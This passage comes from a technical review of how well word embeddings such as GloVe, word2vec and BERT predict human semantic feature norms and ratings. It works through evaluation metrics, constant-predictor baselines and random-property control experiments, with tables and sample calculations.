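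The results are much clearer for the broadest categories. Chersoni and colleagues trained classifiers to tell animate from inanimate nouns and tested them on 152 nouns. GloVe vectors gave 96% accuracy and FastText, a relative of word2vec that also uses parts of words, gave 98%. Always answering "animate" would have scored 83%. GloVe, FastText and three versions of skip-gram all separated concrete from abstract nouns with 100% accuracy, although the test had only 51 nouns. GloVe vectors did worse on finer classes, identifying verbs of cooking with 73% accuracy and verbs of saying with 50%, which is slightly worse than always giving the more common answer.

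### Social, mental and emotional ratings

The Binder ratings suit this kind of comparison better than lists do, because every word has a value on nearly every property. Utsumi used them in *A Neurobiologically Motivated Analysis of Distributional Semantic Models* (2018) and found that text-based vectors predicted social and cognitive properties quite accurately, emotional ones less so, and perceptual, motor, spatial and temporal ones worse. Utsumi's fuller 2020 study used skip-gram, GloVe and count-based vectors, each trained on two corpora. According to Carter and colleagues, the vectors again predicted social, causal and cognitive properties best and predicted brightness and speed badly, but they had some success with shape, vision and sound. Predictions were worse for abstract words than for concrete words on every kind of property except emotion.

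Chersoni and colleagues took in a wider range of vectors, most of them trained on the same 3.9 billion words of web text and Wikipedia, and mapped them to the ratings by PLS with 30 components. They report two rank correlations. One takes a single word and compares its predicted and actual ratings across all the properties. The other takes a single property and compares predictions and ratings across all the words. They also measured retrieval, and they ran everything again with random vectors. A selection of their results:

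| Vectors | Correlation within a word | Correlation within a property | Right word in top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.76 | 0.69 | 58% |
| Skip-gram, two-word window | 0.80 | 0.74 | 64% |
| Skip-gram, grammatical contexts | 0.82 | 0.77 | 74% |
| BERT, averaged last layer | 0.82 | 0.77 | 76% |
| Random vectors | 0.20 | −0.01 | 1% |

Random vectors contain no information about words but still score 0.20 in the first column, so the second column is the safer guide to whether a mapping predicts a property. In that column, the best static vectors match BERT. Chersoni and colleagues found no significant difference in the kinds of property that static and contextual vectors predict, and suggest that BERT's advantage is in tracking how a word's meaning changes between sentences. BERT's input vectors also do well, scoring 0.74 in the study by Herasimchyk and colleagues.

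In Chersoni and colleagues' study, the mappings did best on cognition, causation, social life and, less expectedly, taste. They did worst on space and time. Results also varied widely within domains. Among the visual properties, the mappings did well on colour, motion and shape but badly on "bright" and "dark", and they predicted "fast" much better than "slow". They also did well on "loud", "music", "landmark" and "scene", although they did not do well on most spatial properties. Predictions were best for nouns naming mental things and worst for adjectives.

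The studies don't quite agree on how well embeddings predict emotion. Utsumi found it only moderately predictable in 2018, while Chersoni and colleagues found good correlations, better for negative emotions than for positive ones. They suggest that different training text may explain why their scores were higher overall than Utsumi's. Lenartowicz and Plisiecki's more recent result for the pleasantness of words, based on thousands of words instead of a few hundred, also points to good prediction.

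### Brightness, shape and the senses

Carter and colleagues chose brightness and shape because earlier studies had found brightness hard to predict and shape easy. They used a small neural network as the mapping and tested it with ten-fold cross-validation. They used the Binder ratings for shape and two sets of ratings for brightness. The first set came from Solomon and Thompson-Schill, who had people place just over 40 nouns, such as "snow" and "charcoal", on a scale from white to black. Carter and colleagues calculated the second by subtracting Binder's "dark" ratings from the "bright" ones.

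Besides word2vec, they tried last-layer BERT vectors, averaged over about 250 sentences per word. Their baseline was one-hot vectors, which have a 1 in a different position for each word and zeros elsewhere. These identify a word but contain no information about its meaning. The table gives R², here the squared correlation between predictions and ratings.

| Property and nouns | One-hot | Word2vec | BERT-base | BERT-large |
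|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, nouns chosen for it | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.59 |
| Brightness, Binder, concrete | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Brightness, Binder, concrete and abstract | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Shape, Binder, concrete | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Shape, Binder, concrete and abstract | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

Shape is far easier to predict than brightness, as expected, but the choice of nouns matters almost as much as the choice of property. Vectors from BERT-large explain more than half of the variance in brightness for the nouns chosen to span the scale, but none of it for Binder's 274 concrete nouns. Carter and colleagues point out that brightness hardly matters for many of the Binder nouns, such as "chair", whose values cluster in the middle of the scale. The set chosen to span the scale is small, so its scores are imprecise. By a standard approximation,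 an R² of 0.59 from about 40 nouns is compatible with a true value between roughly 0.37 and 0.76, and word2vec's 0.09 is barely distinguishable from zero.

The two shape rows show a different effect. When Carter and colleagues added the abstract nouns, for a total of 433 nouns, word2vec's R² rose from 0.60 to 0.80, but its mean squared error stayed at 0.02. The predictions were no more precise, but the ratings were more spread out, because abstract nouns are at the bottom of the shape scale. The one-hot network has no information about a new word, so its error roughly measures this spread. That error rose from 0.04 to 0.11, so word2vec's error went from half of it to less than a fifth. Much of the higher R² therefore reflects the easy distinction between things that have a shape and things that don't.

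Carter and colleagues also took BERT's vector for "charcoal" from phrases such as "the brightness of charcoal", hoping that the prompt would improve predictions. It generally didn't, and for shape with BERT-large it lowered R² on concrete nouns from 0.72 to 0.41. Using a single fixed vector for each word was apparently not what limited the predictions.

*Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts* (2026) covers more of the senses. It reports ridge regressions that predicted 11 kinds of rating for 2,859 concepts, with a mean rank correlation of 0.62 on held-out concepts. All 11 correlations were significant against randomly permuted data. The correlation was highest for vision (0.78) and lowest for taste (0.39). This is nearly the reverse of the Binder results, where taste was among the best-predicted domains. The language, vectors and words all differ, and any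 of them could explain the reversal. For example, if few of the Chinese concepts have a taste, the order among the rest is mostly noise, and a rank correlation gives that noise full weight.

High scores for perceptual ratings are also easy to misread. Binder's raters judged how far a word calls to mind a characteristic shape or colour, but did not say which one. As Utsumi pointed out in 2018, the ratings give the salience of an attribute but not necessarily its value. A mapping can learn that bananas have a typical colour without any information about yellow. This may explain a conflict in the older results. Colour is one of the better-predicted visual properties in Chersoni and colleagues' study, but when Sommerauer and Fokkens tested whether word2vec vectors could separate yellow things from others, the classifiers did poorly on this and other perceptual properties. They did better on functions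 and on properties that affect how people behave towards a thing. Solomon and Thompson-Schill's brightness ratings do record a value, so BERT-large's 0.59 is more interesting than the higher scores for shape, although the sample is small.

### Projecting words onto a line between opposites

The mappings described so far were all learned from human ratings. *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features* (Grand, Blank and colleagues, 2022) uses ratings only to check its results. Its method defines a direction in the embedding with a few words that name the two ends of a scale.

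For size, the words at one end are "large", "big" and "huge", and those at the other are "small", "little" and "tiny". Subtracting each small word's vector from each large word's vector gives nine differences, and their average is the direction g. This equals the average vector of the large words minus the average vector of the small words:

$$g = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{a \in \text{large}}\ \sum_{b \in \text{small}} (v_a - v_b) = \bar v_{\text{large}} - \bar v_{\text{small}}$$

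The score of a word w is its dot product with this direction:

$$s(w) = v_w \cdot g = v_w \cdot \bar v_{\text{large}} - v_w \cdot \bar v_{\text{small}}$$

A word therefore scores high if it is more similar to the large words than to the small ones. Suppose "elephant" has an average dot product of 0.5 with the large words and 0.2 with the small ones, and "mouse" has 0.3 and 0.4 (invented numbers). Their scores are 0.3 and −0.1, so projection ranks the elephant as larger. Written as a sum over training words, projection is a mapping with six terms whose coefficients are fixed in advance, at one third for each large word and minus one third for each small one.

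The nine differences for a property point in only loosely similar directions. In the study's preprint, *Semantic projection* (Grand, Blank and colleagues, 2018), the typical angle between one difference and the average of the other eight was 57 degrees, compared with about 85 degrees between a difference and the average for another property. The differences for one property therefore have something in common, but a single pair of opposites would be an unreliable guide. Subtracting one end of the scale from the other is also essential. When Grand and colleagues used only one end, the median correlation with human ratings was 0.06. "Large" and "small" appear in many of the same contexts, and the subtraction presumably removes what they share.

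For the main test, Grand and colleagues used GloVe vectors and nine categories of words, including animals, clothing, professions, cities and first names. Most categories had 50 members. They paired the categories with 17 properties wherever the combination made sense, and 25 people rated the members of each pair's category on its property from 0 to 100. They excluded four pairs, such as clothing by size, because the raters hardly agreed, which left 52.

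The median correlation between projections and ratings was 0.47, and 25 of the 52 pairs had a correlation above 0.5. Grand and colleagues also found that the projection put two words in the same order as the raters did a median of 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The ratings were reliable, with a median correlation of 0.94 between two halves of the raters, so disagreement among raters explains little of the projections' error. Correcting for it raises the median correlation between projections and ratings only from 0.47 to 0.52.

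Results for individual pairs varied widely. First names by gender scored 0.94, while cities by cost scored −0.15 and professions by location (indoors or outdoors) −0.12. Gender and danger worked for every category that Grand and colleagues paired them with, but intelligence worked for only some. Size, a perceptual property, worked for animals and mythological creatures. Text may therefore convey a property for one category but not another, and an average over categories would hide this difference.

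Words with extreme ratings account for part of the agreement. When Grand and colleagues removed the ten words with the most extreme ratings, the median correlation among the 32 pairs that were significant on both measures fell from 0.61 to 0.47. The reliability of the ratings also fell, from 0.95 to 0.90, and the two declines did not differ significantly.

The median of 0.47 is lower than the 0.7 and above that fitted mappings reach on the Binder ratings, but the task is harder in two respects. The method can't adjust its direction to fit the ratings, and it ranks animals only against other animals, so distinguishing animals from cities doesn't raise its score. The 0.47 may therefore be better evidence for a claim about size itself.

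### The pattern and the comparison behind it

The proposed explanation for the pattern rests on the fact that these vectors come from text alone. According to Chersoni and colleagues, people learn abstract concepts mainly through language, so text should contain plenty of information about cognition and social life, whereas knowledge of physical things also depends on handling and seeing them. Explaining the perceptual successes requires a further assumption, that speakers describe some of their experience often enough to affect the co-occurrence counts. Grand and colleagues suggest that this may vary between the senses. If speakers describe smells, for example, in many different ways, each word appears in fewer contexts and its vector becomes noisier. Lucy and Gauthier took their results as a reason to train language systems on perception as well as text. Utsumi concluded more mildly in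 2018 that text may often be enough for practical purposes.

Any such ranking of properties treats a higher score as a sign of more information in the vectors. Yet the studies behind it measured different things:

| Study | Words | Properties | Mapping | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Făgărășan and colleagues | 538 nouns | 2,526 listed | PLS | average precision 0.29–0.37 |
| Lucy and Gauthier | 597 nouns | 775 listed | logistic regression | F1 for each property |
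| Chersoni and colleagues | 534, mixed | 65 rated | PLS | rank correlation 0.69–0.77 |
| Grand and colleagues | up to 50 per category | 17 rated | antonym projection | median correlation 0.47 |
| Carter and colleagues | 274 or 433 nouns | shape | neural network | R² 0.60 or 0.80 (word2vec) |
| *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts* | 2,859 concepts | 11 rated | ridge regression | mean rank correlation 0.62 |

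Results in different rows can't be compared, and few papers explicitly try. Comparing properties within one study can also mislead, even though the words and the measure are the same. On Binder's concrete nouns, word2vec explains 60% of the variance in shape and 2% in brightness, but this doesn't prove that text conveys shape and not brightness. The one-hot network's squared error was 0.04 for shape and 0.01 for brightness, so people's brightness values for these nouns barely differ, and there was little for any mapping to predict. On the nouns that do differ in brightness, BERT-large did about as well as word2vec does on shape.

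Listed properties have a similar problem. A category such as "is a bird" applies to dozens of the nouns in a typical set of norms, while many perceptual properties apply to only a handful. A classifier with five positive examples has less to learn from than one with forty, whatever the vectors contain. Lucy and Gauthier required at least five concepts for each property but did not match the perceptual and non-perceptual properties on number of concepts, so their gap of 7 to 24 points could come partly from the number of examples. So could the older contrast between taxonomic and attributive properties, unless the two kinds were equally common in the data.

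## What each score measures and what a predictor that ignores the word can earn

With PLS and BERT's input vectors, Herasimchyk and colleagues got an F1 of 0.25 on the McRae norms and a rank correlation of 0.74 on the Binder ratings. These scores are not directly comparable as measures of how much information the vectors carry about each set of properties, because each measure has its own highest possible value and most give some credit to a predictor that ignores the word's vector. A score is hard to interpret without knowing both the highest possible value and what such a predictor would score.

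### Scores for listed properties

F1 at 10 looks only at the ten properties with the highest predicted values for a word. Precision is the share of those ten that the norms list for the word. Recall is the share of the word's listed properties that appear among the ten. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, and for a word with m listed properties and h correct guesses it simplifies to

$$F_1 = \frac{2h}{10 + m}$$

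Suppose the norms list 13 properties for "raven" and the top ten predictions include four of them. Precision is 0.40, recall is 0.31 and F1 is 8/23, or 0.35. For a word with 13 listed properties, an F1 of 0.25 means that about three of the ten predictions are correct.

Ten correct guesses would still give "raven" only 20/23, or 0.87, because three of its properties don't fit into the top ten. McRae concepts have between 6 and 26 properties, so the highest possible F1 is 0.75 at one end of that range and 0.56 at the other. Only a word with exactly ten properties can score 1. One Buchanan concept has 148, which limits it to 0.13. Some researchers instead set the cut-off for each word to its number of listed properties. Every word can then reach 1, but Herasimchyk and colleagues object that this makes words hard to compare with each other. (Lucy and Gauthier's F1 is a different quantity, because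 it scores one property at a time.)

Average precision uses the whole ranking. At the position of each listed property, one computes the share of properties up to that point that the norms list, and then averages these shares. If a word has three listed properties and they rank first, third and sixth, the result is

$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{1}{1} + \frac{2}{3} + \frac{3}{6}\right) = 0.72$$

Mean average precision is the average of this score over all test words. Mistakes near the top of the ranking matter most. In this example, moving the first property down one place lowers the score by 0.17, while moving the last one down one place lowers it by 0.02.

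### Scores for ratings

For ratings, R² compares a mapping's squared errors with those of a constant:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}$$

Suppose three words have smell ratings of 1, 3 and 5, and the mapping predicts 2, 3 and 4. The squared errors sum to 2 and the squared deviations from the average rating sum to 8, so R² is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. Predicting the average, 3, for every word gives an R² of 0, so R² already compares the mapping with a constant predictor.

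Other studies, including Carter and colleagues', use the squared correlation, which can give poor predictions a high score. For words rated 1, 3 and 5, it equals 1 for the predictions 2, 3 and 4, but also for 4, 3 and 2, which put the words in reverse order. By the formula above, those reversed predictions score −1.25. A constant predictor, which ignores the words and predicts the average of the other ratings, produces the same reversed predictions in leave-one-out testing. It predicts 4 when the first word is left out, 3 for the second and 2 for the third, because leaving out a higher rating lowers the average of the rest. The correlation is therefore −1, and squaring it gives a perfect score.

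Spearman's rank correlation replaces the values with their ranks before correlating them. Utsumi's *A Neurobiologically Motivated Analysis of Distributional Semantic Models* uses it instead of squared error because the study concerned the order of the values, not their absolute size. But a table of ratings can be ranked within each row or within each column, and the resulting correlations measure different things.

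### Within one word or across words

Here are invented ratings for three words and four properties. The last row shows the output of a constant predictor, which gives every word the same profile, such as the average profile of several hundred training words.

| | Vision | Touch | Smell | Sad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 5.4 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| hammer | 5.2 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| coffee | 4.4 | 2.0 | 5.5 | 0.3 |
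| constant predictor | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.8 |

Start with the correlation within a word. For "dog" and "hammer", the constant profile has the four properties in the right order, so the correlation is 1. For "coffee", vision and touch are each one rank off and smell is two ranks off. With d for these differences and n for the number of properties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \cdot (1 + 1 + 4 + 0)}{4 \cdot 15} = 0.4$$

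The average is 0.8, even though the predictions for "dog" and "hammer" are the same. When the correlation is computed across words, the same predictor gets no credit, because its three predictions for smell are all 1.5 and have no order to correlate with the ratings.

Now take a predictor with the opposite strengths. It gives only each word's distance above or below the average of the three words:

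| | Vision | Touch | Smell | Sad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | +0.4 | +0.5 | 0 | +0.3 |
| hammer | +0.2 | +1.0 | −2.5 | −0.3 |
| coffee | −0.6 | −1.5 | +2.5 | 0 |

Every column has the words in the right order, so the correlation across words is 1 for all four properties. The correlations within words are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4. Their average, 0.53, is lower than that of the predictor that ignores the words.

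Pooling the cells causes the same problem for R². The constant predictor has a negative R² for each property separately, but an R² of 0.45 when measured against one average for all twelve ratings. The pooled R² is positive because the predictor's constants reflect the generally higher ratings for vision than for sadness.

Real ratings have the same structure. *Improving Interpretability of Lexical Semantic Change with Neurobiological Features* points out that vision ratings are high for both "coffee" and "dog", though their taste and movement ratings differ. The best published evidence of how much this matters is *Collecting and Predicting Neurocognitive Norms for Mandarin Chinese* (Qiu, Hsu and Chersoni, 2023). They collected ratings for translations of the Binder words and predicted them from several kinds of vectors, including random ones. Their methods included ridge regression, a small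 neural network and a random forest, which averages many decision trees.

| Method | Within a word: FastText | Within a word: random | Across words: FastText | Across words: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.49 | −0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.36 | −0.02 |
| Neural network | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.04 |

A regression on random vectors can do no better on new words than predict each property's average. The forest and the neural network apparently came close to this, while ridge regression probably fitted more of the noise and did worse. Random vectors can therefore understate what a constant predictor would score. On these ratings a constant predictor would probably score about 0.5 within a word, so only about 0.2 of FastText's 0.70 depends on the vectors. Across words, nearly all of its 0.49 does. Sparse count vectors with the random forest scored 0.50 within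 a word, which is probably about what a constant predictor would score, and 0.07 across words.

The problem also affects comparisons between kinds of words. Utsumi scored properties across words, which is the safer choice, but scored word categories within words, across the properties of each word. Words for humans, mental actions and social actions scored well, while many other action and property words scored badly. A category whose usual profile is close to the overall average has an advantage, whatever the vectors contain. Since 434 of the 535 Binder words are nouns, the average profile is mostly a noun's, which may hurt adjectives and verbs. This can't be the whole explanation, because the words for mental and social actions are verbs and scored well. A constant predictor's score for each category would show how much of the difference comes from closeness to the average.

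Squared error also needs to be compared with the error of a predictor that ignores the word. *Improving Interpretability of Lexical Semantic Change with Neurobiological Features* reports a mean squared error of 0.57 for its linear mapping from BERT to the Binder ratings, a typical error of about 0.75 points on a scale from 0 to 6. Whether that is good depends on how widely the ratings vary around each property's average, and the paper doesn't report the error of a constant predictor. The 0.57 is also slightly too low, because it is the lowest error on the test words at any point during training.

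### Ranking properties by how common they are

For lists of properties, Rosenfeld and Erk did include a baseline that ignores the vectors. It counts how many training words have each property and gives every test word the same ranking, with the most common property first. Its mean average precision and that of linear PLS were:

| Dataset | Frequency ranking | Linear PLS | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
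| McRae | 0.108 | 0.317 | 0.209 |
| Vinson–Vigliocco | 0.174 | 0.312 | 0.138 |
| General Inquirer | 0.215 | 0.495 | 0.280 |
| WordNet | 0.303 | 0.442 | 0.139 |

The vectors appear to convey WordNet's categories better than the McRae properties if we compare raw scores, but worse if we compare margins over the frequency ranking. WordNet lists every category above a word, up to the most general. "Dance" counts as an art and an activity, but also as an "entity", like every other noun. A ranking that starts with the most general categories is therefore partly right for thousands of words. The frequency ranking's score comes from the property table alone, so only the margin above it can come from the vectors.

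Small differences between margins mean little, because going from 0.30 to 0.44 may be harder or easier than going from 0.11 to 0.32. A mapping can also beat the frequency ranking with very crude information, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. On the WordNet set, the best method's precision was 0.64 for nouns and 0.20 for verbs. Nouns and verbs have different general categories there, so giving each its own fixed list would probably beat a single list for both, without any information about the particular word.

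### Comparing neighbours

Neighbourhood accuracy measures how well the predicted profiles preserve the similarities between concepts, without scoring individual properties. Suppose the three words with profiles most similar to that of "raven" in the norms are "crow", "owl" and "pigeon". If the three nearest to its predicted profile are "crow", "pigeon" and "bat", the accuracy is two thirds. Făgărășan and colleagues' retrieval test instead checked whether the word's own profile was among those nearest to the predicted one.

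Herasimchyk and colleagues used ten neighbours and report 0.37 for McRae, 0.18 for Buchanan and 0.56 for Binder. The score expected by chance depends on the number of candidate words. The candidates seem to be the words in one test part, since random property tables score what guessing among that many words would give. Ten guesses include the right word 19% of the time among about 54 McRae words, but only 2% of the time among about 444 Buchanan words. So although the McRae score is twice the Buchanan score, it is about twice chance, while the Buchanan score is about eight times chance.

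### What keeps a score below its maximum

The zeros in sparse norms put a low ceiling on the rank correlation within a word. Suppose a method ranks a word's m true properties above all the others, but gives each of the M properties a slightly different value. The norms treat all the zeros as tied, so the arbitrary order among them counts as error. Ignoring differences in strength among the true properties, the correlation is

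$$\rho_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{3m(M-m)}{M^2-1}}$$

The highest possible Spearman correlation is about 0.12 for a word with 13 of McRae's 2,526 properties, and about 0.09 for a word with 11 of WordNet's 4,431. Linear PLS scored 0.077 on McRae and 0.067 on WordNet in Rosenfeld and Erk's comparison. These scores look low, but both are more than half the maximum. On WordNet, the frequency ranking scored 0.063, almost the same as PLS, although the two differed clearly in average precision.

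Methods that give many properties the same value can exceed this ceiling, because their ties match the ties in the norms. Label propagation takes properties from a few neighbours and can leave most other properties tied. Its best variant reached 0.281 on McRae. Some of its large lead in rank correlation may therefore come from ties rather than better use of the vectors. Its lead over linear PLS in average precision was much smaller, 0.361 against 0.317.

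Properties that belong to a single concept also limit the scores, since a mapping can't learn them when that concept is held out. They make up 67% of the properties in McRae and 37% in Buchanan. In McRae, they account for about 1,700 of the 7,259 concept-property pairs, or roughly three of an average word's 13 properties. If a mapping ranked the other ten properties perfectly and the three unlearnable ones near the bottom, average precision would be about 0.77. F1 at 10 would fall less, since ten learnable properties are enough to fill the top ten.

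None of this explains why F1 on McRae is only 0.25. *LLMs Explain't* (2026), like Herasimchyk and colleagues' earlier paper, uses the property table to predict itself to test whether the fitting method also limits the score.

Scores also fall when a mapping predicts true properties that the norms don't list. In Rosenfeld and Erk's example, the McRae norms list a tail for the squirrel and the zebra but not for the tiger, so a correct prediction that the tiger has a tail counts as an error. Suppose three of a mapping's top ten predictions for a word are in the norms, four are true but unlisted and three are false. If the word has 13 listed properties, the F1 is 0.26, although 70% of the predictions are true.

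### Filling the gaps with a language model

People recognise far more properties than they list. *AI-enhanced semantic feature norms for 786 concepts* (Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "has a long neck". Most people list it for giraffes and swans and little else, but when asked, they agree that it is true of a duck, a beer bottle and a cello. Asking people about every combination of concept and property would take millions of judgements, so Suresh and colleagues had language models make most of them.

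Suresh and colleagues began with properties that people had listed for 786 concrete things, and kept about 8,200 of those properties. People then judged whether the property was true of the thing in a random sample of 10,545 pairs. They were unanimous on 6,122, which the researchers used to test the models. Flan-T5, an open model from Google, matched people well but answered "true" too often, so the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o check its positive answers. They used this procedure to label the remaining pairs, about 6.4 million, and call the resulting norms NOVA.

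| | People's lists only | NOVA |
|---|---|---|
| Properties per concept | about 20 | about 700 |
| Properties true of only one concept | 78% | 5% |

Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that some of the added properties are false. They report a d′ above 3 for their procedure. This measure compares a judge's acceptance rates for true and false pairs, and a judge who accepts 93% of the true pairs and 7% of the false ones has a d′ of 3. That is good discrimination, but most of the 6.4 million pairs are false, so accepting even 1% of the false ones would add about 75 wrong properties per concept, several times the number people had listed. The test also left out the pairs that people disagreed on, which are presumably the hardest.

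A separate experiment suggests that most of the new structure is real. Suresh and colleagues chose 1,424 sets of three words for which NOVA and the people's lists differed on which of two words was closer to a third. In NOVA, for example, "accordion" is closer to "flute" than to "geyser", while in the lists the reverse is true. The majority of 31 participants sided with NOVA on 86% of the sets. FastText vectors matched people's choices on 60% of the same sets. The 86% shows that the gaps in the lists distorted the similarities between concepts, but it doesn't measure NOVA's accuracy on ordinary comparisons, because the sets included only cases where NOVA and the lists differed.

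A fuller table like NOVA would give a mapping many more examples of each property and would count fewer true predictions as errors. But F1 at 10 couldn't exceed 0.03 for a concept with 700 properties. A frequency ranking would also do better, as it does on WordNet, because many properties would apply to a large share of the concepts. Language models supplied most of NOVA's positive entries, so a mapping from word vectors to NOVA would largely predict the judgements of other systems trained on text, and a high score could partly reflect errors that the vectors and the language models share.

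## Experiments with random and meaningless properties

One way to test a mapping's score is to replace the real properties with arbitrary ones that have nothing to do with what the words mean. In such a control task, the researcher keeps the same vectors and fitting method and checks how much of the score remains. In August 2025, Herasimchyk and colleagues built several control tasks from the McRae, Buchanan and Binder norms. They concluded that mappings "can successfully predict even random information" and that the scores mostly reflect the method and the shape of the property table. Only some of their results support these conclusions, and working out which ones requires calculations they didn't publish.

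They set out to reproduce the mappings of Chronis and colleagues, who had used vectors from BERT's eighth layer, and of Chersoni and colleagues, who had used the last layer. For their own tests they used layer 0, PLS with 25 components for McRae, 80 for Buchanan and 20 for Binder, and ten-fold cross-validation. They then swapped the real properties for four kinds of false ones:

- **Fully random:** every cell of the table holds a random number.
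- **Shuffled:** each word has as many properties as in the norms, but they are random ones.
- **Random hypernyms:** in the McRae norms, each word's categories (the raven's are "bird", "animal" and "scavenger") give way to the same number of random categories, such as "fruit" or "building". All other properties stay as they were.
- **Word length:** each cell holds the difference between the number of letters in the word and in the name of the property.

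They also calculated a self-mapping ceiling for most of the property tables by using each one as its own input, so the mapping had to predict a held-out word's properties from those same properties. In each cell of the table below, the first number is the score from BERT's vectors and the second is the ceiling.

| Properties | McRae (F1) | Buchanan (F1) | Binder (rank correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|
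| Real | 0.25 / 0.27 | 0.18 / 0.22 | 0.74 / 0.90 |
| Random hypernyms | 0.23 | | |
| Shuffled | 0.10 / 0.13 | 0.06 / 0.11 | 0.30 / 0.59 |
| Word length | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.71 / 0.73 |
| Fully random | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.52 |

A network with one hidden layer scored within 0.03 of PLS on the real, shuffled and fully random properties.

The January 2026 follow-up, *LLMs Explain't*, has three of the same four authors and uses the earlier code and data. Its numbers for the norms are identical, so the two papers amount to one set of experiments, but the follow-up makes stronger claims. It says the shuffled properties reach "nearly the same scores" as the real ones, although in its own table they reach 33% to 41% of the real scores.

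### Why fully random numbers score 0.01

Herasimchyk and colleagues treat the 0.01 for fully random properties as the natural floor. On the McRae and Buchanan norms, though, it appears to be a by-product of the scoring. F1 at 10 counts a property as true of a word if its cell is above zero. If every cell holds a positive random number, all 2,526 McRae properties are true of every word. Any ten guesses are then correct, but they cover only a tiny share of the true properties:

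$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot 10}{10 + 2526} = 0.008$$

This rounds to 0.01, and a perfect mapping would score the same as a useless one. It also explains why the self-mapping ceiling is 0.01. The word-length table shows the problem most clearly, because it too has a positive number in nearly every cell. With this table as its own input, the mapping recovers 93% of the nearest neighbours of the McRae words, so it must reproduce the table quite well, yet its F1 is still 0.01. The arithmetic fits Buchanan less well, giving 0.005 with 3,981 columns and 0.002 with the 11,443 columns of the fitted matrix.

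Chronis and colleagues had run into the same problem with the real Binder ratings. Precision is always 1 there because every word has a value for every property, so they used squared error instead. Herasimchyk and colleagues also avoid F1 for the Binder ratings, but they use it for the random and word-length versions of McRae and Buchanan.

As a result, the difference between 0.10 for shuffled properties and 0.01 for fully random ones is not evidence about BERT. Herasimchyk and colleagues take it as a sign that a mapping can learn random properties to some degree as long as the table stays sparse. But no mapping could have scored better than 0.01 on the fully random table, so that score can't serve as a baseline for the sparse table.

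### What the shuffled properties kept

The 0.10 for shuffled McRae properties still needs an explanation, because it is too high for the procedure in the paper. According to the text, a word with four properties receives four random ones "out of all possible features in the respective norm". If every property is equally likely, nothing about a held-out word can help to predict which ones it received. An average McRae word has 13.4 properties, so the expected number of correct guesses among ten is

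$$10 \cdot \frac{13.4}{2526} = 0.053$$

and the expected F1 is 2 × 0.053 / (10 + 13.4), or about 0.005. The published score is more than 20 times as high. On Buchanan the same calculation gives 0.003 at most, and the published score is 0.06.

Random properties would produce such scores if they were drawn in proportion to how often they appear in the norms. Drawing uniformly from the 2,526 distinct properties makes "is made of metal" as rare as a property that people listed for a single word. Drawing from the 7,259 word-property pairs keeps common properties common, so a constant predictor that gives every word the ten most common properties will often be right.

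An F1 of 0.10 corresponds to 1.17 correct guesses per word. To reach that, a constant predictor's ten properties would need to apply to an average of about 63 words each, or 12% of the words. This is plausible for the most common properties in a set of concrete nouns. On the real McRae norms, Rosenfeld and Erk's ranking of properties by frequency had an average precision of 0.108, so guessing common properties clearly gets some credit. The study's code is public, so anyone can check which kind of draw it makes.

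If this explanation is right, the shuffled score is a baseline for the real score, which is a more useful interpretation than the one Herasimchyk and colleagues give it. A constant predictor's number of correct guesses depends only on how many words have each of the ten properties it predicts, not on which words they are, so it would also score about 0.10 on the real McRae norms. About 0.15 of the real score of 0.25 would then depend on the vectors, as would about 0.12 of the 0.18 on Buchanan.

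The Binder result looks similar, although neither paper explains what shuffling means for a table in which every property has a rating. The score of 0.30 suggests that the shuffle preserved at least part of the difference between properties with generally high and generally low ratings. A constant predictor gets credit for that difference. The score of 0.01 for fully random numbers fits too, because all properties in that table have about the same average. A true constant predictor might score higher than 0.30, perhaps about 0.5 as on Qiu and colleagues' Mandarin ratings, because PLS probably fits some of the noise in the shuffled table, which lowers its score.

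### Neighbours at chance level

Neighbourhood accuracy can test the constant-predictor explanation, because a constant predictor doesn't distinguish between words and so can't do better than guessing on this measure. The last row below gives the score expected from guessing among the words in one test part.

| Properties | McRae | Buchanan | Binder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.37 / 0.49 | 0.18 / 0.28 | 0.56 / 0.92 |
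| Shuffled | 0.19 / 0.23 | 0.02 / 0.07 | 0.19 / 0.47 |
| Fully random | 0.19 / 0.22 | 0.02 / 0.04 | 0.19 / 0.45 |
| Word length | 0.25 / 0.93 | 0.06 / 0.86 | 0.30 / 0.95 |
| Guessing | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.19 |

The shuffled and fully random properties score exactly the same as guessing, so the shuffled tables' scores of 0.10, 0.06 and 0.30 did not come from information about individual words. The obvious remaining source is the averages of the properties.

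*LLMs Explain't* calls the same shuffled scores "competitive" and says that they approach their ceilings. The scores are not competitive, because guessing does equally well. They are close to the ceiling on McRae (0.19 against 0.23) only because that ceiling is near chance, and they are far below it on Binder (0.19 against 0.47). The 2025 paper had described them more accurately, as low and unaffected by how the random properties were chosen.

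The real properties score above chance on all three norms, so the vectors help to predict which words have similar profiles. Herasimchyk and colleagues accept this, but argue that the mapping shows only similarity between words.

### Two readings of the self-mapping ceiling

The self-mapping ceiling is surprisingly low. When the McRae norms are mapped to themselves, the mapping scores only 0.27, even though its input contains the correct answers. A program that copied its input to its output would score about 0.85 on an average word, because its top ten properties would all be correct and the norms list 13.4 properties for such a word.

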